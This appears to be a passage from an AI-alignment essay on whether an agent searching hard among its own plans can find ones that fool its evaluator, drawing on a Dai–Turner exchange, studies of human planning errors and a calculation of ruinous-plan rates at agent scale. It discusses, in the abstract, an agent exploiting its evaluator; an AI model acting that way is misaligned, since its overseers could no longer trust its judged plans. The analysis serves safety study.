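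Dai compared an agent's evaluator to charitable funders who judge proposals from many applicants. The funders know that some proposals will exploit their weaknesses, and they try to make their judgments harder to fool instead of giving up on evaluation. Turner thought this was sensible in a world that already contains people seeking status and power, but argued that someone designing a system from scratch shouldn't build such applicants into it.

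However, an outside party's search can change the options a person comes up with on their own. Morris and colleagues' results suggest that a snack designed to be irresistible will come to mind unprompted when someone is hungry, once they have enjoyed it often enough.

### Small errors and ruinous ones

The measured errors are frequent and mostly small. In the thesis study, many predictions were within five or ten days of the actual date. But a long tail of students finished much later than predicted, and almost nobody finished much earlier. The average error doesn't show this tail, which contains the most damaging mistakes.

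Nobody has measured ruinous errors in a comparable way. Sects and ideologies show that people can reason themselves into disaster, but nobody has counted the far larger number of plans and ideas that came to nothing. Someone who makes ten plans a day makes about 180,000 in fifty years. If one plan in a million were ruinous, that person would have an 83% chance of never making one, and could truthfully report that their plans seldom fool them badly. An agent with the same error rate that made a million plans a day would average about one ruinous plan a day.

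That calculation assumes that the agent searches no harder for each plan than a person does. Choosing among two to four options is only one or two bits of selection, and none of these experiments had people choose among thousands of their own plans. Human experience is fair evidence that a light search through familiar ideas usually goes well, but it doesn't show how much stronger a search would have to be to start finding ruinous plans.
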